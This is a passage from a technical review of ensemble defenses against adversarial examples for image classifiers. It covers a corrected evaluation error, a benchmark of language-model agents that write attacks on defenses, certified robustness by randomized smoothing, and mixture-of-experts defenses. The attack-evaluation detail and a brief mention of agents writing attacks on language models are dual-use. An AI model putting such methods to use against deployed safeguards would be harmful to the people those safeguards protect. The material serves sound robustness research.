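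Fort discovered the mistake before the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. An independent version of the attack, written to track the size of the perturbation, did not reproduce the published results, so Fort examined the evaluators' private code. Jie Zhang, the paper's first author, agreed with the diagnosis by email on December 10. Two days later Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly acknowledged the error: "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that."

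| Evaluation at ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| First version of the new attack, with the error | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Corrected attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

After the correction, accuracy still dropped, but by less than first reported. The corrected drop was 87% of the original on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100. The corrected CIFAR-10 accuracy is still well below the 19.8% that the first version had reached before it repeated the final stage.

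This error made a defense look too weak, whereas every earlier mistake in evaluating these ensembles made a defense look too strong because the attack missed adversarial examples. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value only if every altered image stays within the perturbation budget, so an evaluator has to check this as well as the strength of the attack.

Zhang and colleagues added a safeguard for this. A separate script now checks the finished adversarial examples, instead of relying on the attack program to enforce its own limit. The check is simple, because it only has to compare each altered image x′ with the original x and confirm that

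max over pixels of |x′ − x| ≤ 8/255.

It doesn't depend on how the attack works, so a mistake in the attack's loops can't hide from it.

### How much robustness was left

Fort maintained that the defense was still meaningfully robust. Under attacks that stayed within the budget, Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a version that combined all 54 layers of its network. Fort considered this version much stronger than the one Zhang and colleagues had trained from the public demonstration code.

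The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Fort called the result preliminary, and like any attack result it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. It is far below the 46% to 48% measured with AutoAttack, and below the 42.7% of the best adversarially trained network. But an ordinary network keeps almost no accuracy at this budget, so either CIFAR-100 figure is consistent with some real robustness.

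Zhang and colleagues could not test the strongest versions of the defense. The original paper reported its best results with larger models, longer training and adversarial training, but its authors had not released those models or the code to train them. The 78.1% claimed for CIFAR-10 with adversarial training therefore remains largely untested by the corrected attack. But that figure rested on AutoAttack, so the corrected attack does remove the main reason to believe it.

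Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most agreed with the network's wrong answers, seeing a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. If a perturbation changes what people see, the network has arguably made no mistake.

Two chosen images and a short list of answers can't show how often this happens. CIFAR images are so small and blurry that people may misjudge some of them even without an attack. Evaluators also apply the same standard to adversarially trained networks, with the same perturbation limit. This effect could explain the gap between the two kinds of defense only if perturbations changed what people see much more often for this defense than for adversarially trained networks, and nobody has measured that.

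There seems to be no later version of the defense. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists Fort's publications up to 2026, and judging by their titles, none is a revised defense. The list does include a companion paper on how standard attacks fool only the final layer.

### Known techniques, applied carefully

Zhang and colleagues broke the defense with methods that were all at least two years old. They argue that breaking a defense no longer requires new research ideas, only applying known ones rigorously until the defense fails or nothing is left to try. Tramèr and colleagues reached a similar view in 2020 after breaking 13 defenses. The error in the first version shows that such rigor is hard even for specialists.

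Most of the defense's components had also failed before, including random transformations, predictions from inner layers and imitations of biological vision. Zhang and colleagues think a defense built from such ideas needs unusually strong evidence, but they don't think it was a mistake to try. Adversarial training succeeded only after researchers returned to an idea that others had tried and dismissed.

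The same kind of failure has occurred in defenses that use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to clean an image before classifying it. *Auto-ART* reports that their robustness collapsed once evaluators computed gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly, even when the defense took a majority vote over several runs. It recommends testing such defenses with at least 50 random draws.

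### Can a language model break these defenses?

If breaking a defense mostly takes known techniques, a program might be able to do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this as agents, which write, run and revise code by themselves. Carlini and his coauthor Tramèr had helped to evaluate Ensemble Everything Everywhere and to break the three ensembles of 2020.

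They searched more than 600,000 papers for defenses with public code. They found 211 suitable papers but could run the code from only 46, mostly because the other code relied on outdated software. They got 51 implementations from these 46 papers and added 24 defenses from a self-study course, which use similar ideas but have short, clean code. For each defense, the agent gets the code and 1,000 images and must return the images altered within the usual budget. The agent counts as breaking the defense if it cuts accuracy to less than half its original level.

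The agent works through four steps. It runs the defense on an image, makes the whole computation differentiable, tries FGSM and extends that attack to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model for real code in the March 2025 version of the paper, the agent completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11.

Many of the failures had little to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Other attacks failed because the defense contained a step with no useful gradient, which is the problem BPDA solves. In one case the agent replaced the missing gradient with the gradient of the sum of all the pixels, which isn't zero but has nothing to do with the class. When PGD failed because of obfuscated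 gradients, the agent never found a remedy.

The benchmark includes several ensembles that human experts had already broken, including EMPIR, but none of the models tested in March 2025 broke them. The models' best attack on the error-correcting code lowered its accuracy from 89.0% to 62.9%, while Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to below 5%. For Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the only recorded attack lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%. The models could have learned about some of the published attacks in training, but this seems to have helped little. Even giving an agent the paper that described a successful attack didn't significantly improve its results.

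| Agent | Real defenses broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The last two rows come from the July 2025 conference version, in which Carlini and colleagues tested newer models. The share of real defenses broken by the best single model rose from 21% to 30% between the two versions. Success on the exercises predicted little about success on real code, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched Opus 4 on the exercises but broke fewer than half as many real defenses.

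These scores are for models from 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. *Auto-ART* still listed the gap between exercises and real code as an open problem in April 2026, but it relied on the March 2025 scores. *Claudini* (2026), which studies language models rather than image classifiers, reports that AI agents wrote attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and argues that every new defense should be tested against automated attacks of this kind.

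## Where combining models does add robustness

The ensembles that failed under strong attacks mostly had members with little robustness of their own. Combining networks works better when the members are trained on adversarial examples, and it can also increase certified robustness, which is guaranteed by a mathematical proof. Pairing a robust network with a more accurate one recovers accuracy on unaltered images but slightly reduces robustness.

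### Adversarial training for the whole ensemble

In 2018, Grefenstette and colleagues asked whether a defender with twice the usual computing budget should build one larger network or two of the ordinary size. They used adversarial training throughout and trained the pair in two ways. In one, they trained each network on attacks against itself and averaged their outputs afterwards. In the other, they ran a seven-step attack on the averaged output and updated both networks to lower the ensemble's loss. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8/255.

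| Defense | Unaltered images | 500 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 84% | 44% |
| One wider network, about twice the size | 85% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained separately | – | 47% |
| Two networks, trained as one ensemble | 87% | 52% |

At roughly equal total size, the jointly trained pair beat the single network by five points, while the separately trained pair only matched it. The single network was not at a disadvantage in size, because its layers were one and a half times as wide as those of each network in a pair, which gave it slightly more than twice as many weights as each.

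Joint training makes the members depend on one another. In an ensemble of four, individual members correctly classified only 49% to 79% of unaltered images and 24% to 44% of attacked images, while the full ensemble reached 88% and 50%. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member is more confident on images where it is robust, and so has more weight in the average for those images, but they did not test this. Going from two members to four hardly improved robustness.

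They also attacked the members' average loss, their highest loss and a randomly chosen member at each step, but said they could not rule out a stronger attack. A stronger attack could erase a five-point lead. Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports that AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for 48 of 49 models, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them. Later work by Dbouk and Shanbhag still found a modest gain under a stronger attack, ARC. Choosing at random among five separately trained networks was about four points more robust than using one network.

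Combining robust models can also recover accuracy on unaltered images. In *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (2020), eight networks trained against Euclidean perturbations of size 0.22 were together as robust as one network trained at 0.5, and their accuracy on unaltered images was 6.4% higher. The larger perturbation size is 2.3 times the smaller, somewhat below the factor of √8, or 2.8, expected for eight linear models with perpendicular gradients. But the comparison is between eight networks and one, so it doesn't show how well a single network eight times the size could do.

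The benefit may not carry over to other kinds of data. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tested 12 detectors of malware, spam and network intrusions with 15 attacks. Neither ordinary ensembles nor existing forms of ensemble adversarial training reliably made the detectors more robust to adaptive attackers. The paper's method, which trains on several attacks and searches for the best weight for each, did better in their tests.

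On CIFAR-10, the highest scores of 2024 came from scaling up a single network and its training data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images for one network trained on 500 million samples. In the same study, a network with 79 million parameters scored a percentage point higher than an older one with 267 million. Three copies of the smaller network would have fewer parameters in total than the older one, but nobody seems to have repeated the 2018 comparison at this level.

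### Randomized smoothing

These accuracies are upper bounds, whereas randomized smoothing gives a lower bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. It needs only one network because the votes come from noisy copies of the same input.

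Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The runner-up can have at most the remaining votes, so a simpler and slightly more cautious version is R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and 90% of the votes for "frog", the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

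The proof considers the worst network that could have produced those votes. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud. The shift does most damage if the network's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to it. In that case the share of votes for "frog" falls from Φ(1.28) to

Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ),

which reaches one half when ‖δ‖ is 0.32. With any other boundary, the share falls by no more than this. The argument covers every perturbation of that length, whatever method an attacker uses to find it, so a stronger attack cannot overturn the result. Gradient masking is irrelevant too, since the proof never uses a gradient.

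The guarantee covers only the label's stability, and a stable label can still be wrong. Evaluators therefore report certified accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly labeled and certified at a given radius. The guarantee also depends on an estimate of p_A. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that the estimate was too high. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, this method can only establish that p_A is above about 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.8σ.

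A Euclidean radius also guarantees little under the usual ℓ∞ budget. A change of 8/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than five times the example's radius of 0.32. That radius covers uniform changes of only about 1.5 steps on the 256-level scale. More noise permits a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5.

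### Averaging networks before the vote

An ensemble can enlarge the radius by making the votes more consistent. For each noisy copy of the input, the defender averages the outputs of several networks and counts the result as one vote. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) explain the benefit in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*. Noise makes the gap between a network's score for the right class and its scores for the others vary from copy to copy, and the vote is wrong whenever another class scores higher. Averaging reduces the part of this variation that the networks don't share.

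Suppose the lead follows a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The vote is then right with probability Φ(m/s), and the certified radius is σ · m/s. If M networks have the same mean and spread, and their fluctuations have a correlation of ρ, averaging leaves m unchanged and multiplies s by

√( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M ).

With ten networks and ρ = 0.8, this factor is 0.906. In the earlier example, the share of correct votes rises from 90% to 92.2%, and the radius grows from 0.32 to 0.35. The radius would be 0.43 if ρ were 0.5, and averaging would not increase it if the networks fluctuated in perfect correlation (ρ = 1).

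Horváth and colleagues found that ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than their best member's. Their best averages were 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. In the simple model above, a 5% gain from ten networks would correspond to a correlation of about 0.9, and a 21% gain to about 0.65.

Running ten networks on 100,000 noisy copies takes a million network runs per image. The defender could instead run a single network on more noisy copies, but that would only make the estimate of p_A more precise without changing p_A itself. With 100,000 runs in total, and after allowing for sampling error, the single network in the example would get a certified radius of about 0.316, while ten networks run on 10,000 copies each would get about 0.340. The ensemble therefore certifies a larger radius with the same number of runs per image, though training it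 takes ten times as much compute. Horváth and colleagues also reduced the number of noisy copies by a factor of up to 55 for cases where the defender only needs to certify a radius chosen in advance.

In *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that standard ensembles improve certified robustness only marginally. They proved that an ensemble of smooth models is certifiably robust only if its members have diverse gradients and large confidence margins. They then trained the members for both properties and certified larger radii on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. GAL and TRS also aimed for diverse gradients, but the evidence for their robustness was that an attack had failed. Yang, Li and colleagues used the vote count to certify each image, so a mistaken theory of diversity would lead to small radii rather than false claims of robustness.

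### An accurate network paired with a robust one

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lets an ordinary network correct those mistakes without retraining either network. The method relies on the fact that a robust network is usually more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack, whereas a fooled ordinary network is often almost certain of its wrong answer.

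The mixture gives class i the probability

(1 − α) · gᵢ(x) + α · hᵢ(x),

where g is the accurate network, h is the robust one, and α is at least ½. MixedNUTS reduces g to a single vote, with 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest. The accurate network can therefore add at most 1 − α to any class, and it cannot overrule the robust network when that network's lead exceeds (1 − α)/α.

With α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.25. Suppose the accurate network gives "cat" a probability of 1. If the robust network gives "frog" 0.50 and "cat" 0.35, the mixture gives them 0.40 and 0.48 and answers "cat". If the robust network gives them 0.70 and 0.20, the mixture gives them 0.56 and 0.36 and answers "frog". On unaltered images, the accurate network thus decides the cases where the robust network's lead is small, while an attacker who fools the accurate network still has to bring the robust network's lead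 below the threshold. MixedNUTS also rescales the robust network's logits to lower its confidence in uncertain answers while keeping its confident answers confident.

| Dataset | Classifier | Unaltered images | Adapted AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust network alone | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixture | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust network alone | 75.22% | 42.67% |
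| CIFAR-100 | Mixture | 83.08% | 41.80% |

The robust networks alone were tested with the standard AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the mixture has almost twice as many parameters as its robust member but needs only 25% more computation per image.

Reducing a network to a single vote shatters its gradient, so Bai and colleagues adapted the attack by computing gradients on a smooth copy of the mixture, which used the accurate network's original probabilities and mostly bypassed the rescaling. When they left out the bypass on CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 42.97% instead of 41.80%, and the black-box part of AutoAttack succeeded on 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed, compared with none when the bypass was included.

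The claim is also easier to believe than most in this field, because the mixture is slightly less robust than its robust member, whereas BAT was reported to be far more robust than either of its networks. Bai and colleagues submitted MixedNUTS to RobustBench, but no other team seems to have published an attack designed for it.

By the team's count in 2024, the mixture ranked third in robustness among RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models and second for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It ranked that high because its robust members were the leading single networks when the team chose them. The ranking is therefore not evidence that combining networks raises the highest robust accuracy.

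### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that decides how much each contributes to the answer for a given image. Many designs run only the one or two experts that the router weights most heavily, so the model can grow without more computation per image. An attacker can use a perturbation to fool an expert or to make the router send the image to a weaker one.

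In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of a standard CIFAR-100 network with experts. When one expert runs at a time, the modified network uses nearly the same computation per image as the original. The experts improved robustness under PGD and a stronger variant called AutoPGD, but almost only when combined with adversarial training. In some models, certain experts were more robust when the researchers switched off the router and used them for every image, which showed that the router was failing to pick the most robust path. One group of these experts kept about 25% accuracy under PGD, up to 7.5 points more than the ordinary network.

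Several recent papers claim larger gains. AdvMoE (2023) alternates between adversarially training the router and the experts. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents JTDMoE, which mixes a robust mixture of experts with an ordinary one, much as MixedNUTS mixes two networks. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) averages nine experts with weights that depend on the image. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) takes its experts from a path between two networks that resist different kinds of perturbation.

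| Defense | Data and ε | Accuracy under PGD | Strongest other test | Tested by another team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvMoE | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.7% | 44.2% (AutoAttack) | Yes, by two |
| JTDMoE | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74.6% | 54.6% (AutoAttack) | None found |
| Divided We Fall | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 64.2% | None | None found |
| Robust CurveMoE | ImageNet-100, 4/255 | – | 38.2% (attack on the router and an expert) | None found |

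The AdvMoE figures come from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who trained their own copy. Meymani and Razavi-Far trained another and measured 42.5% accuracy under PGD. On images of house numbers, their copy's accuracy fell from 42.7% after 50 attack steps to 8.3% after 100, so a short attack can make the model look much more robust than it is.

JTDMoE's accuracy fell 20 points when AutoAttack replaced PGD, and other results in the same paper suggest that the PGD attack was weak. An ordinary mixture of experts kept 52.5% accuracy when PGD attacked the whole model, but 3.1% when PGD attacked only the experts. The whole model classified the altered images in both cases, so the first attack missed adversarial examples that existed for about half the images. Using a smooth approximation of the router's choice lowered accuracy only from 52.5% to 46.0%. The paper also lists 45.6% for JTDMoE when AutoAttack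 targets its ordinary half, but the tables define that column in two ways. If the figure is the full model's accuracy under that attack, JTDMoE's robust accuracy is at most 45.6%, not 54.6%.

The attack in *Divided We Fall* shows plainer signs of failure. Undefended networks kept 37% to 46% accuracy against it, whereas an undefended network in Grefenstette and colleagues' tests kept 4% at the same budget. One adversarially trained network had 41.5% accuracy after a single FGSM step at ε = 0.03, but 58.1% after 100 steps of PGD with restarts at the slightly larger 8/255. Athalye and colleagues list a one-step attack beating an iterative one as a warning sign. Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that their gradients are not masked, because the attack passes through the router and all nine experts, but they ran neither AutoAttack nor any black-box attack. The 64.2% is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

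Zhang and Wang also tested their own design with a stronger attack, which pushes the router towards the expert trained for a different kind of perturbation and fools that expert at the same time. It lowered the mixture's accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 42.0% under AutoAttack to 38.2%, the same as an ordinary single network under AutoAttack with the same budget. On CIFAR-100, the mixture's accuracy fell to 14.6%, below the single network's 17.6%. The mixture was still about four points more accurate than the single network on unaltered images from both datasets.

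They then relaxed the rule that excludes experts with a serious weakness to any one kind of perturbation. The ImageNet-100 model seemed to improve under AutoAttack, from 42.0% to 47.5%, but its accuracy fell to 15.7% under the attack on the router and expert.
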